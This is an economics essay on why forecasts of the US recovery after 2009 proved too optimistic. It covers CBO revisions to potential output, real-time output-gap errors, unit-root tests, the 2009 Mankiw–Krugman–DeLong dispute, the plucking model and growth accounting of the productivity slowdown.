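Between January 2007 and February 2014, the CBO lowered its projection of potential output in 2017 by 7.3%, according to the summary of its 2014 report quoted in beSpacific's *Revisions to CBO’s Projection of Potential Output Since 2007*. That is more than three times the CBO's 2011 estimate of the damage from the crisis and recession.

*Potential Output Revised Downwards* (2014), a post on a macroeconomics class blog, gives part of the report's breakdown of the reduction. About 65% of the reduction corrected the CBO's earlier overestimates of growth trends. Some inputs had already been growing slowly for a few years before 2007, but the CBO had treated this as temporary. Lower labour force participation accounted for about 40% of the reduction. The two shares overlap because participation had begun to decline before the recession.

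By early 2015 the total cut had reached about 9%, and about half of it reflected trends that had begun before the recession, according to Brookings' *The Bad News in the CBO Report*. The part due to older trends had hardly changed, going from 4.7% (65% of 7.3%) to about 4.5% (half of 9%), so the CBO seems to have attributed almost all of the new cut to the recession, the weak recovery and other factors. It had expected productivity growth to rebound once the economy recovered. When that did not happen, its economists considered slower adoption of new skills and technology, lower research spending and a slowdown in information technology as possible causes, but they were not sure of the explanation.

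The CBO continued to cut its estimates of potential output. On EPI's index, potential output for the third quarter of 2016 was 128.5 in the CBO's 2008 outlook and 115.1 in its 2017 outlook, about 10% lower. Actual output was 114.0, which was 11% below the 2008 projection but only 1% below the later estimate. From early 2013 to the third quarter of 2016, potential output grew by 2.5% a year in the older outlook and 1.6% in the newer one.

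The size of the revision depends on the starting year. *CBO Keeps Revising Down Potential GDP*, from the Center for Economic and Policy Research, compares estimates for nonfarm business alone. In 2005 the CBO put potential growth in that sector at 3.43% a year for 2000 to 2015. It later cut the estimate to 2.45%, which lowered the sector's projected potential output for 2015 by 13.3%. The 2005 projection came soon after the productivity boom of the late 1990s, which had led the CBO to raise its estimates repeatedly.

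If about half of the CBO's cuts to its estimates of potential output reflected trends that began before the recession, as the CBO judged in hindsight, forecasts built on those estimates would have been too high even without a financial crisis. But older trends are hard to separate from the recession's damage when both reduce the same inputs.

Forecasters also had some reason not to cut their projections of potential output sooner. The CBO had lowered its projections during the recessions of 1990 and 2001 and later raised them again. A forecaster who remembered those episodes might have waited to see whether the weakness after 2009 would last.

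### How unreliable output gaps are at the time

Economists already had good evidence that early estimates of the output gap were unreliable. Orphanides and van Norden (2002), in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time*, tested methods of separating the trend in American output from the business cycle. For each quarter they estimated the gap with only the data available at the time, then again with the same method and the data available in early 2000. The revisions were about as large as the gaps.

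The working-paper version, Orphanides and van Norden (2001), covers eight methods and the years 1966 to 1997. For five of the methods, the early and late estimates had opposite signs more than 40% of the time. A policymaker relying on one of these five would often have thought output was below potential when the later estimate put it above, or the reverse.

The main source of error in estimates of the output gap was the trend, which was hard to estimate at the end of the available data. An economist looking back at 1975 can draw a trend through the years on both sides of it, but in 1975 only the earlier years were available. A straight trend line showed a deep slump at the time. With another 25 years of data, the same method put the 1975 gap close to zero, because growth had slowed and the old line had been too steep. More accurate GDP figures would have helped only a little, since revisions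 to the data usually changed the gap by less than 2% of output.

Inflation should in principle help estimate potential output, since it tends to rise when output exceeds potential. Two of the eight methods used it, but they were no more reliable than the others. They required estimates of extra parameters, which introduced more errors.

The revisions also persisted, with a correlation from one quarter to the next of 0.80 to 0.96, depending on the method. If errors faded steadily at those rates, 40% to 85% of an error would remain after a year. An economist who misjudged the gap in one forecast would probably misjudge it in the same direction in the next.

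These methods were mechanical and did not include the CBO's production function. But Orphanides and van Norden also cite revisions to the Federal Reserve staff's estimates for the 1980s and early 1990s, which used much more information and judgement. The root-mean-square error of the early estimates, measured against later ones, was 2.84% of output, while the gap had a standard deviation of 2.44%. If a forecaster assumes that gaps close in four years, an error of 2.84% changes the growth forecast by 0.7 percentage points in each of those years. That is about half of the Federal Reserve policymakers' average error from 2010 to 2016.

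### Why a lower estimate does not prove lower potential

By 2017, the CBO's cuts to its estimates of potential output had almost closed the measured output gap, and many economists concluded that the lost output would never be recovered. Coibion and colleagues tested whether estimates of potential output can support that conclusion. They collected the estimates that the Federal Reserve staff, the CBO, the IMF and the OECD had made at the time, and examined how these changed after shocks, which are events that move output for reasons largely unrelated to its recent path.

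The demand shocks included unexpected changes in interest rates, news about military spending and other surprises in government spending. Earlier research had found that their effects on output fade, so they should not change potential output. Supply shocks, such as changes in productivity, taxes and the supply of oil, have lasting effects that potential output should reflect.

For each shock, Coibion and colleagues regressed the growth rate of estimated potential output on the shock's current and past values. The coefficient on the shock's value three quarters earlier, for example, measures how much a shock changes growth three quarters later. Adding up the coefficients gives the effect on the level of potential output. They did the same for actual output and compared the results.

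The estimates of potential output moved after demand shocks. When interest rates rose unexpectedly, output fell for a time, and the estimates then drifted down and stayed down. Unexpected government spending pushed them up in the same way. After productivity and tax shocks, the estimates moved in the right direction but took about two years to catch up with output. After a cut in the oil supply, they rose while output was falling, though this result disappeared in one alternative version of the test.

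The Hodrick–Prescott filter, a simple formula that draws a smooth line through past output, reproduced nearly all of these movements. It cannot distinguish one cause of a fall in output from another. The CBO's method is much more elaborate, but it also estimates trends in productivity and labour from recent data. It relies on unemployment to correct for the cycle, so if weak demand leads people to stop looking for work or firms to put off investment, some of the effect probably ends up in the estimated trends.

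The CBO's downward revisions are poor evidence that potential output fell. The agency would have cut its estimates gradually whether productivity growth had slowed or demand had stayed weak for years, so the cuts show only that output stayed low, which was already known.

Coibion and colleagues give an example from the 1930s. The filter, applied to American data as they came in, would have shown the output gap closing between 1934 and 1936, in the middle of the Great Depression, and an economist who relied on it would have declared the recovery complete far too early. Output then grew rapidly, and the estimated trend began to rise again.

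Official estimates of potential output respond slowly to productivity shocks, which supports a different explanation of the forecast errors. If productivity growth slowed before the recession, as some growth-accounting studies find, the estimates would have remained too high for some time afterwards. But they should have fully reflected a single shock in about two years, and the CBO was still cutting its estimates in 2015. Either there were more negative shocks or its economists were slow to recognise a lower growth rate.

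### The replies

Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, has pointed out that weak demand can reduce potential output for a time, because firms invest less in a slump and people out of work for long periods lose skills. In that case, official estimates should fall. Coibion and colleagues answer that such effects should fade, yet demand shocks also moved the CBO's forecasts of potential growth five years ahead. Those forecasts did generally respond less than the CBO's estimates of current potential.

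Another reply is hysteresis, the idea that a recession can itself do lasting damage to potential output. Coibion and colleagues consider the evidence for it scant and note that most studies find no permanent effect of interest rate or spending shocks. Their argument is weaker for 2009, because the shocks in those studies were mostly modest and their effects may not be a good guide to those of a financial crisis that kept unemployment high for years.

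The statistical results have limits too. For the Federal Reserve staff's estimates since 1987, all three kinds of demand shock had a significant effect on estimated potential output after two years, and none had a significant effect on actual output. But the differences between the two responses were not significant either. The data alone are too noisy to show that estimated potential had changed even though output had recovered, so the argument also relies on the many earlier studies in which the effects of demand shocks fade. Ramey (2018) discussed the paper when it appeared and nevertheless found the evidence convincing. The paper had used her measure of military spending shocks.

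The alternative estimate of the gap is the most doubtful part. Coibion and colleagues used a statistical model of output growth and unemployment, assuming that demand shocks have no permanent effect on output. They estimated that the gap widened by about 5 percentage points between early 2007 and early 2017. Their other methods gave increases of 5 to 10 points. If these estimates are right, potential output slowed much less than the CBO thought, and the CBO's forecasts for 2014 and 2015 failed mainly because demand never caught up.

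Such a large gap is hard to reconcile with low unemployment. In the CBO's version of Okun's law, a gap of 5% goes with an unemployment rate about 2.5 points above its sustainable level. Unemployment was between 4% and 5% by then, so a 5% gap would imply a sustainable rate of only about 2%. Coibion and colleagues point to weak wage growth, low use of factory capacity and low labor force participation as signs that there was more slack than the unemployment rate indicated. The faster growth of 2017 to 2019 suggests that some slack remained, but probably much less than 5%.

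Their criticism of the revisions holds even if their own estimate of the gap is too large. To show that potential output really slowed, an economist needs evidence that does not come from smoothing past output, such as data on productivity and on why people left the labour force.

### What the CBO changed

The basic procedure changed little before the recession. CBO (2001) said its method was largely the same as in 1995, apart from adjustments for new data and recent events. Forecast errors after 2009 led CBO to make larger changes to its assumptions.

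Until 2014 the CBO assumed that output would return exactly to potential. It then assumed that output would settle half a percent below potential, as CRFB's *Not Living Up to Potential* explains. Half a percent was the average shortfall from 1961 to 2009, and extending the average to 2014 would have roughly doubled it. The change lowers forecast growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year if the gap closes over five years.

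CBO's view of productivity had a larger effect. The agency stopped counting on a full rebound. Shackleton explained in *Why Is CBO's Projection of GDP Growth Slower Than Past Rates* that CBO expected some of the past decade's weak growth in total factor productivity to persist over part of the next. In its 2017 review of its forecasting record, CBO said past errors were one reason it had changed how it forecast productivity.

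*Estimating and Projecting Potential Output Using CBO’s Forecasting Growth Model* (Shackleton, 2018) describes the revised method. Potential output is still a key input to the CBO's economic forecasts, and the model helps keep the agency's projections of workers and capital consistent with its projections of tax revenue. A CBO presentation (2025) still referred readers to that paper.

In its February 2026 outlook, the CBO projected that potential output would grow by 2.1% a year to 2030 and actual output by 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. The outlook includes no rebound like the one the CBO projected in 2013, so its accuracy will depend mostly on the estimate of trend growth.

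## Statistical tests of whether output returns to its old trend

The CBO expected a rebound because it assumed that output returns to potential. Since the early 1980s, economists have tested whether American output has usually returned to its old trend after a recession, using little more than output data. In March 2009 the question led to a public dispute over the White House's growth forecast. The tests have never settled the question, mainly because recoveries take years and there have been few of them.

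### Two models of a slump

Let y be the logarithm of output, so that growth rates simply add up from year to year, and let g be trend growth. A trend-stationary series returns to a fixed trend line after a shock:

y(t) = a + g × t + c(t)

The line is a + g × t, and c(t) is the deviation from it, which fades with time. In a series with a unit root, shocks leave a permanent effect on the level. The simplest case is a random walk with drift:

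y(t) = y(t−1) + g + e(t)

Here e(t) is the new shock in year t, and nothing in the equation ever reverses it.

After a slump, a forecaster using the first model predicts that output will return to its trend line, so growth must exceed g for a while. A forecaster using the second model predicts growth of g from the depressed level. Suppose trend output is 100, actual output is 95 and the forecast is for seven years ahead.

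| Assumption | Output after seven years | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Full return to a 2.5% trend | 118.9 | 3.3% |
| No return, growth of 2.5% | 112.9 | 2.5% |
| Full return to a 1.5% trend | 111.0 | 2.2% |

Seven years of data would probably be enough to rule out the first line of the table if it were false. The other two lines are hard to distinguish using output alone, since their growth rates differ by about a quarter of a percentage point a year. American output grew by 16.3% from 2009 to 2016 on the Bureau of Labor Statistics index, which would raise output from 95 to 110.5. That is close to the third line, but a permanent loss followed by growth of 2.2% a year would fit the data just as well.

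Unemployment helps to show whether output is making up lost ground. On Fernald and colleagues' version of Okun's law, unemployment should fall by about 3.3 points if output is making up a 5% loss, and stay the same if output is only growing at its trend rate. By January 2016 it had fallen by 4.6 points, which suggests a return to a slower trend, though the drop in labour force participation makes this less certain. Economists at the Federal Reserve put a lot of weight on unemployment figures. Fleischman and Roberts (2011), in *From Many Series, One Cycle*, combined data on output, hours, employment and the labour force to estimate the business cycle, and found the unemployment rate especially useful.

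### Forty years of tests

Until the 1980s, most economists treated output as fluctuating around a fixed trend line, as Rudebusch recalls in *The Uncertain Unit Root in Real GNP* (1993). Nelson and Plosser challenged this view in *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series* (1982). They tested 14 annual series (Campbell and Perron 1991), some more than a century long, and could not reject a unit root for output, among others.

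A unit root test estimates what share of a deviation from trend survives from one period to the next. If the share is exactly 1 (the "unit" in the name), the deviation never fades. If it is 0.95 a quarter, 36% of the deviation is left after five years and 13% after ten. The test starts by assuming that the share is 1 and rejects this only if the data would then be very unlikely, so a failure to reject does not show that output has a unit root.

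Tests can also err in the other direction, by finding a return to trend where there is none. *Are Output Fluctuations Transitory?* (Campbell and Mankiw, 1987) cites a simulation in which economists fitted a trend line to 100 quarters of artificial data that had no tendency to return to any trend. They typically estimated that 91% of a shock survives each quarter, which implies that only 2% remains after ten years, although all of it remains in these data.

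Campbell and Mankiw therefore modelled growth rates, which leaves open whether the level of output returns to a trend. They used quarterly gross national product, a measure close to GDP, from 1947 to 1985. In most of their models, an unexpected 1% fall in output lowered the long-run forecast by 1.3% to 1.9%, because output tended to keep falling for a while and then did not recover. In three of the more complicated models the loss faded, though 40% to 60% of it remained after five years. They conceded that the data could not rule out a return to trend after twenty years. They also found much less persistence in figures going back to 1869, but distrusted the figures from before 1929.

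A standard test cannot distinguish a trend that bends once from a unit root, however much data there is, because it treats the bend as a shock that never faded. As a compromise, *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (Perron, 1989) allowed the level of the trend to drop in 1929 and its slope to change after 1973. Perron could then reject a unit root for most series. On this view, output returns to its trend after nearly all recessions, and only rare breaks have lasting effects. But Perron chose the break dates knowing the history. When Zivot and Andrews estimated the break date from the data for the same post-war years, they could not reject a unit root. Forecasters in 2009 also had no way to tell from past output whether 2008 was an ordinary shock or another break.

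The most damaging criticism of these tests came from Christiano and Eichenbaum (1989), in *Unit Roots in Real GNP: Do We Know, and Do We Care?* The full abstract is "No, and maybe not." Models in which output returns to its trend differ from models in which it doesn't only in how a shock changes the forecast for the infinitely distant future, and about forty years of data contain almost no information about that. Economists' results therefore depend on how they model the short run. Estimates from a model with two lags of growth and two of past shocks seemed to reject a return to trend, while estimates from a model with three of each favoured one.

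Christiano and Eichenbaum then generated 2,000 artificial histories, each 151 quarters long, from the three-lag model, in which output always returns to trend. They applied the two-lag test to each. In 74% of the histories, it rejected a return to trend at least as strongly as it had with the real data. Under the textbook formula, this should happen about 4% of the time. With histories from a second trend-stationary model, the figure was 35%. So the test would probably produce similar evidence against a return to trend even if output did return. They thought "we don't know" was the right answer even at a horizon of five years.

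Knowing that output has a unit root doesn't tell a forecaster how big a rebound to expect. A series has a unit root if any part of a shock is permanent, even if it recovers most of its losses. If one of the five lost points in the example never came back and the other four did, output would have a unit root, but the seven-year forecast would be 117.7, nearly as high as with full recovery.

Diebold and Senhadji rejected this agnosticism in *Deterministic vs. Stochastic Trend in U.S. GNP, Yet Again*, arguing that the choice matters for forecasts some years ahead and that tests over long spans of data can be informative. Such tests do tend to favour a return to trend. Menzie Chinn recounts in *Interesting Econometric Result of the Day* that he and Yin-Wong Cheung rejected a unit root in annual data for 1869 to 1994, but could reject neither a unit root nor a return to trend in post-war quarterly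 data. DeLong and Lawrence Summers (1988) had found that lasting output shocks were largely a post-war phenomenon. Statistical tests cannot establish whether the economy of the 1890s is a better guide to 2009 than that of the 1970s.

Cushman (2016), in *A Unit Root in Postwar U.S. Real GDP Still Cannot Be Rejected*, collected 33 published results for post-war output, of which 12 rejected a unit root. Some of these rejections could be false, because ten independent tests of a true hypothesis at the usual 5% level will produce at least one false rejection 40% of the time. Cushman ran 42 tests on data that stopped just before the recession, corrected for the number of tests and their tendency to reject too often, and found no overall rejection at the 5% level. He adds that this "is not a strong result", since the tests may lack the power to detect a slow return to trend.

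### The quarrel of March 2009

In February 2009 the White House forecast that output would fall by 1.2% that year and then grow by 3.2% to 4.6% a year through 2013. The Council of Economic Advisers defended the forecast by arguing that recessions are followed by rebounds. Greg Mankiw, the Harvard economist who had written the 1987 paper with Campbell, objected in a blog post, *Team Obama on the Unit Root Hypothesis* (2009). He wrote that the council was raising its forecast of future growth because current growth was low, and so was assuming that output is trend-stationary.

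The council had shown that growth was fast after most recessions ended. Mankiw replied that nobody knew when this one would end. He would predict above-normal growth after the recession if he knew its end date, but a forecast made in March 2009 had to allow for the recession continuing. He added that the council's chart left out the 1980 recession, after which growth averaged less than 1% over two years because another recession followed.

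The same chart showed faster recoveries after deeper recessions, which looks like evidence of a return to trend. Mankiw conjectured instead that both falls and rises are bigger in turbulent times. For example, if growth is normally distributed with a mean of 2.5% and a standard deviation of 2 points, it averages −1.0% in years when output falls and 2.9% in years when it rises. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the averages are −2.4% and 4.3%. Deeper falls then go with stronger rises, even though the best forecast before knowing whether output will fall or rise is still 2.5%.

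Brad DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, answered the same day. His post survives in *曼昆和克鲁格曼争论经济增速预测* (2009), a Chinese forum's copy of the exchange. He argued that forecasters have to look at unemployment as well as output, because a fall in output will probably be permanent if unemployment does not change but will probably reverse if there is a big rise in unemployment. On average, half of any deviation of unemployment from its mean disappeared within two years, and each extra point of unemployment meant an extra three-quarters of a point of growth over those two years.

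Paul Krugman agreed in *Roots of evil (wonkish)* (2009), and accused Mankiw of "more than a bit of deliberate obtuseness". He thought the unit-root argument did not distinguish slow growth caused by a productivity slowdown, like that of 1973 to 1995, from slow growth caused by a severe recession. Unemployment falls when it is high, and by Okun's law output must then grow fast.

Others doubted that unemployment was such a reliable guide to later growth. Arnold Kling pointed out at Econlib (2009) that the sustainable rate of unemployment also changes over time. Farmer (2015) later argued that the unemployment rate itself has a highly persistent part as well as one that fades. Mankiw suspected that DeLong's relationship came mostly from the boom after 1982, and Phil Rothman of East Carolina University ran the regression for him. Unemployment explained 11% of the variation in later growth, and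 only 5% when eight quarters of that boom were left out. The link was still barely statistically significant, but it gave only weak support for a confident forecast.

Mankiw also offered to bet that output in 2013 would be less than 15.6% above its 2008 level, the increase implied by the White House's forecast growth rates. Krugman did not accept the bet, according to Cushman (2012) in *Mankiw vs. DeLong and Krugman on the CEA's Real GDP Forecasts*.

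### What the outcome showed

Mankiw would have won easily. Output in 2013 was only about 6% above 2008. Private forecasters were also too optimistic, though by much less than the White House. The Blue Chip forecasts of early 2009 implied growth of about 9% over the same period. Some of the White House's error came from underestimating the depth of the recession, which early data understated, but most came from overestimating the recovery. Its forecast implied growth of 17% from 2009 to 2013, but output grew by 8.5%.

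That is good evidence against the forecast but fairly weak evidence for a unit root. If output had grown from its 2009 level at 2.7% a year, the rate Federal Reserve policymakers then considered normal, it would have risen by about 11% by 2013. A forecast of normal growth with no rebound would therefore also have been too high. Mankiw's main reason for caution was that the recession might linger, but it ended in June, three months after he wrote, and the above-normal growth he would have predicted from that point did not follow.

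DeLong and Krugman were right that unemployment would fall, though it fell slowly at first. Scott Sumner concedes this in *The forces of evil easily triumph over Krugman and DeLong*, a post in which he declared Mankiw the winner. Their mistake was to assume that falling unemployment would raise output as much as it had in the past. In mid-2009 unemployment was roughly four points above its post-war average, so DeLong's rule implied three points of extra growth over two years. With trend growth of 2.7% a year, output should have grown by about 8.5% from 2009 to 2011, but it grew by 4.2%.

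Krugman's distinction suggests an explanation that neither side raised in these posts. A country can have a productivity slowdown and a severe recession at the same time. Unemployment would then fall as Krugman expected, while output would fall short as Mankiw expected. The third line of the seven-year table shows this pattern. Break tests on TFP provide evidence on whether productivity had slowed by then.

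Krugman later denied having endorsed the White House forecast and cited a post from January 2009. In *Paul Krugman Denies Having Concurred With an Administration Forecast*, Cushman replied that the post at issue was the one from March, which in effect endorsed the forecast. It seems fairer to say that Krugman endorsed the reasoning behind the forecast than the forecast itself, since in the March post he gives no figure for 2013 and predicts fast growth "if and when that capacity comes back into use".

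### What a forecaster could have known

In his 2012 paper, Cushman concluded that an econometrician using standard methods in early 2009 would have said that Mankiw would probably win and that a rebound of any significance was unlikely. In his 2016 paper, he tested the methods more stringently by forecasting the recoveries from seven post-war recessions with six models, each fitted to the fifteen years before the recession. Output more or less returned to its earlier trend after the recessions of 1969–70, 1980 and 1981–82, but not after those of 1973–75, 1990–91 and 2007–09. The result for 2001 was ambiguous.

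| Model | Typical error, all seven recoveries | Without 2007–09 |
|---|---|---|
| Some shocks last, some fade (output and consumption) | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Some shocks last, some fade (output only) | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| All shocks last (output only) | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| All shocks last (output and consumption) | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| All shocks fade (output only) | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| All shocks fade (output and consumption) | 4.4% | 2.6% |

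The last column is the relevant one for judging people's forecasts in 2009. Across the six earlier recoveries, a simple forecast that output would return to trend was more accurate than a simple forecast that it would not, so the council's belief in rebounds was not foolish. The ranking reversed only when Cushman added the recovery after the 2009 recession.

The best model, which John Cochrane proposed in 1994, did well in both columns. It assumes that households base their spending on the income they expect in the long run. If output drops but spending on services and everyday goods holds up, households presumably think the drop is temporary. If spending drops too, they presumably expect output to stay low. After 2009 this model predicted little recovery. DeLong was right that a forecaster needs a second variable, but consumption predicted the weak recovery better than unemployment did.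 Cushman used revised data from 2014, so the model might have done worse with the figures forecasters had at the time.

### Friedman's plucking model

Milton Friedman had a different reason to expect rebounds. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) traces his "plucking model" to a research summary of 1964 and a further test in 1993. Friedman compared output to a string stretched along the underside of a board, which represents the most the economy can produce. Occasionally something plucks the string downwards. The further it is pulled, the more strongly it springs back, so deeper recessions should bring faster recoveries. The height of a boom should not help forecasters predict the next recession, because output in a boom has only reached its ceiling. In the more usual view, the economy moves both above and below its sustainable level (Probst 2022, *What Would Milton Friedman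 Say about Business Cycles?*).

Dupraz, Nakamura and Steinsson (2019), in *A Plucking Model of Business Cycles*, tested the idea on American unemployment. They found that the size of a rise in unemployment predicted the size of the fall that followed, but the size of a fall did not predict the size of the next rise. Their explanation is that firms readily raise wages but seldom cut them, so strong demand raises pay while weak demand puts people out of work. The asymmetry is also some evidence against Mankiw's turbulence explanation, which implies that big falls in unemployment should tend to come before big rises as well as after them. Lee and Sun (2026) have built a model in which plucking arises from the links between firms and their suppliers.

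The 2007–09 recession fits the pattern well if we look only at unemployment, which rose by five percentage points in less than two years and then fell by slightly more over the next eight. Pflueger's *Discussion*, a set of slides on the paper by Dupraz and colleagues, stresses this contrast between sudden recessions and slow recoveries and relates it to the years after the financial crisis.

Friedman's plucking model fits output poorly. American growth from 2010 to 2014 was about half the rate the White House had forecast, which is hard to call strong, but *Milton Friedman Got Another Big Idea Right*, a column in Financial Advisor, describes it as strong despite weak productivity and credits plucking. The model can explain why people went back to work, but it takes the ceiling on output as given, and a ceiling that rises more slowly will hold output down even after unemployment has recovered.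 Anyone who applied the model in 2009 with the old trend as the ceiling would probably have forecast an even bigger rebound than the White House did, since a ceiling lies above the average path that most forecasters used as their trend.

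## Growth accounting and the timing of the slowdown

Friedman's model does not specify how fast the ceiling on output rises. Economists study this growth with growth accounting, which divides output growth into the contributions of workers, capital and total factor productivity (TFP). In 2017, Fernald and colleagues used it to compare the recovery after 2009 with three earlier ones. They concluded that slow TFP growth and falling labour force participation had held output back, and that both had begun before the recession. If so, forecasters who expected a normal recovery were relying on trends that had already ended. When Fernald and colleagues presented their paper at a Brookings Institution conference, several economists there accepted the accounting but disputed the timing and the causes.

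### Dividing up output growth

The study covers the business sector, because statisticians often measure the output of governments and nonprofit organisations by what goes into it, which makes their productivity hard to judge. It starts from a simple identity, in which the population is everyone aged 16 and over:

output per person = (hours worked ÷ population) × (output ÷ hours worked)

Hours per person depend mainly on how many people are in the labour force, how many of those have jobs and how long they work. Output per hour takes another step. The starting point is the CBO's formula, with workers' qualifications now counted as part of labour. Subtracting 0.3 times output growth from both sides, dividing by 0.7 and then subtracting growth in hours gives:

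growth of output per hour = TFP growth ÷ 0.7 + (0.3 ÷ 0.7) × growth of the capital–output ratio + growth of workers' qualifications

When TFP grows more slowly, firms need fewer new machines and invest less, so capital also grows more slowly. The usual formula counts this as a separate cause, but the rearranged one counts capital separately only if it grows faster or slower than output. If TFP growth drops by 0.7 points and capital keeps pace with output, output per hour slows by a full point, and the rearranged formula attributes all of it to TFP.

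### Taking out the cycle

Raw growth rates understate how weak the recovery was, because output had more lost ground to regain after 2009 than after most recessions. Fernald and colleagues therefore split the growth rate of each series into three parts:

growth = trend + cycle + remainder

The estimate of the cycle uses Okun's law, with changes in unemployment from two quarters earlier to two quarters later and data from 1981 onwards. An extra percentage point of unemployment went with about 2% less business output per person. The trend is what remains after subtracting the cycle, smoothed over a window of up to fifteen years on either side. The remainder is whatever neither the trend nor unemployment explains.

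Growth without the cycle is an estimate of how fast output would have grown if unemployment had not changed. The method works only if unemployment has no long-run trend. Robert Barro, a Harvard economist who commented on the paper, was surprised to find that average unemployment had been stable since 1948. *Declining Desire to Work and Downward Trends in Unemployment and Participation* (Barnichon and Figura, 2016) describes a long decline in unemployment after the early 1980s, which led policymakers to lower their estimates of its normal rate. Such a decline probably matters little over seven years. If it accounted for half a percentage point of the fall in unemployment after 2009, the method would overstate the shortfall in output by about 1%.

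### The shortfall against earlier recoveries

The table compares growth from mid-2009 to mid-2016 with average growth in the seven years after the 1981–82 and 1990–91 recessions and the six years after the 2001 recession. All the figures exclude the effects of the business cycle.

| Contribution to growth (percentage points a year) | Earlier recoveries | 2009–16 | Shortfall | Shortfall over seven years |
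|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour force participation | 0.15 | −0.69 | 0.85 | 6.1% |
| Other changes in hours per person | −0.21 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −1.1% |
| TFP, including the capital that goes with it | 1.48 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 7.0% |
| Capital–output ratio | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.6% |
| Workers' qualifications | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.4% |
| Business output per person | 2.07 | 0.26 | 1.81 | 13.5% |

The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding and compounding. Business output per person grew by 1.72% a year after 2009, but without falling unemployment it would have grown by only 0.26% a year.

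The 7% figure for TFP depends on using the rearranged formula. With the usual formula, TFP accounts for 5.1% of lost output, capital per person for 3.8% and labour for 4.0%. Whether investment was a separate problem therefore depends on how much firms should have invested. Fernald and colleagues note that the capital–output ratio was back on its long-run trend by 2016. Profits, interest and depreciation per dollar of capital had also returned to normal by 2010, so firms don't seem to have been short of profitable capital.

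But by their own account the ratio should have risen above its old trend, because a slowly growing economy needs less investment to maintain a given amount of capital per unit of output. It didn't, so although the case for treating capital as a consequence of slow growth is good, something else probably held investment back too. They suggest greater market power or the relocation of factories abroad, neither of which is obviously connected to the recession. Janice Eberly, who edited the paper, pointed out at the conference that investment had also been weak compared with profits and share prices.

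Forecasters could have foreseen part of the 13.5% in 2009, because the population was plainly ageing.

### A forecast from the trough

To measure what was unexpected, Fernald and colleagues used a second method, a dynamic factor model, which condenses many data series into a few common movements, called factors, and forecasts those. They extracted six factors from 123 quarterly series, including employment, house-building, prices, interest rates and household wealth. They then estimated how each factor depended on the last four quarters of all six, and used these estimates to forecast from the second quarter of 2009 onward. They kept trend growth at its mid-2009 rate, except that they let demographic changes affect participation.

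| Average growth, mid-2009 to mid-2016 (% a year) | Model forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 2.63 | 2.06 |
| TFP | 1.40 | 0.89 |
| Output per hour, business sector | 2.07 | 1.09 |
| Share of the labour force with a job | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| Labour force participation rate | −0.27 | −0.66 |

Like the professional forecasters, the model was too optimistic about output and too pessimistic about jobs. Both errors can therefore occur without wishful thinking or institutional loyalty, since a statistical model has neither. Expecting a normal recovery from a deep recession would produce them. The model's average error of 0.57 points was less than half that of the Federal Reserve's policymakers, but it was built years later, so nobody could have used it in 2009.

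Fernald and colleagues also broke down the GDP forecast error by type of spending. Government purchases accounted for 0.31 of the 0.57 points, of which 0.20 was federal and 0.12 state and local. The federal shortfall came mainly in 2013 and 2014, as the 2009 stimulus ran out and automatic budget cuts took effect. State and local purchases were weak from 2010 to early 2014, because falling house prices had reduced property tax receipts and most states must balance their budgets. Consumption accounted for another 0.26 points, about half of it in housing and financial services. Business investment was almost exactly as forecast.

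Fiscal policy looks like the main cause when the 0.57 points are broken down by spending, whereas TFP and participation do when the same 0.57 points are broken down by production. If output is lower than forecast, some category of spending must be lower too, whatever the reason. Cuts in government purchases would normally also leave more people unemployed than forecast, but employment did better over the whole period than the model predicted. The cuts probably delayed the recovery, since employment growth was below the model's path from 2011 to 2013 and above it afterwards, but they don't explain why output was still so low in 2016, when unemployment was back to normal.

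### When productivity growth slowed

The claim that the recession did not cause the slowdown in TFP depends on the slowdown having come first. Fernald and colleagues tested this by looking for breaks in average TFP growth after removing the effects of the business cycle. A break test compares average growth before and after every possible date and picks the date with the largest difference. It then gives a p-value, the probability of finding a difference at least that large if the average had never changed. A p-value below 0.05 is usually taken as evidence of a break.

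| Breaks allowed | 1956–2016: p-value | Estimated dates | 1981–2016: p-value | Estimated dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.01 | 1973 | 0.38 | 2006 |
| Two | 0.06 | 1973, 2006 | 0.14 | 1995, 2006 |
| Three | 0.01 | 1973, 1995, 2006 | 0.25 | 1988, 1995, 2006 |

Five of the six tests put a break in 2006, and none puts one during or after the recession. But the tests are much better evidence that TFP growth changed at some point since 1956 than that it changed in 2006. Each p-value comes from testing all the breaks together against no breaks, so the 1973 slowdown is enough to produce a low one. In the shorter sample, which excludes that slowdown, none of the tests rejects constant growth.

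A second approach lets trend growth drift a little each quarter instead of assuming a sudden break. Fernald and colleagues used it to calculate how likely each date was to have been the peak in trend growth. The peak most likely came in the late 1990s or early 2000s, and very probably before 2006. Their central estimate is that trend TFP growth fell by 0.72 percentage points between about 2000 and 2007, with a two-thirds chance that the fall was between 0.32 and 1.27 points. This is stronger evidence than the break tests, though the range is wide.

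Barro thought the dating was circular. Both methods use data from the whole period, so low TFP growth after 2010 helps to place the slowdown in 2006. The paper then uses the 2006 date to argue that nothing after 2009 could have caused the low growth. Barro asked whether the methods would still have put the break in 2006 if TFP had grown fast after 2010. TFP also swung widely between 2006 and 2010 because of the recession and the first months of recovery. In his view, the break could as easily have come in 2010.

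A better way to answer Barro is with averages that stop before the recession, since low growth after 2010 can't have affected them. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics data that Fernald and colleagues use for individual industries, business TFP grew by 2.05% a year from 2000 to 2004, 0.32% from 2004 to 2007 and 0.26% from 2007 to 2014. Almost all of the slowdown had happened by 2007. Three years is a short period for averaging a series as erratic as TFP, and 2000 to 2004 may have been unusually good. But growth in business investment in software, research and other intellectual property also slowed mostly before the recession, from 8.1% a year between 1975 and 2000 to 3.5% between 2000 and 2007, and then to about 3%.

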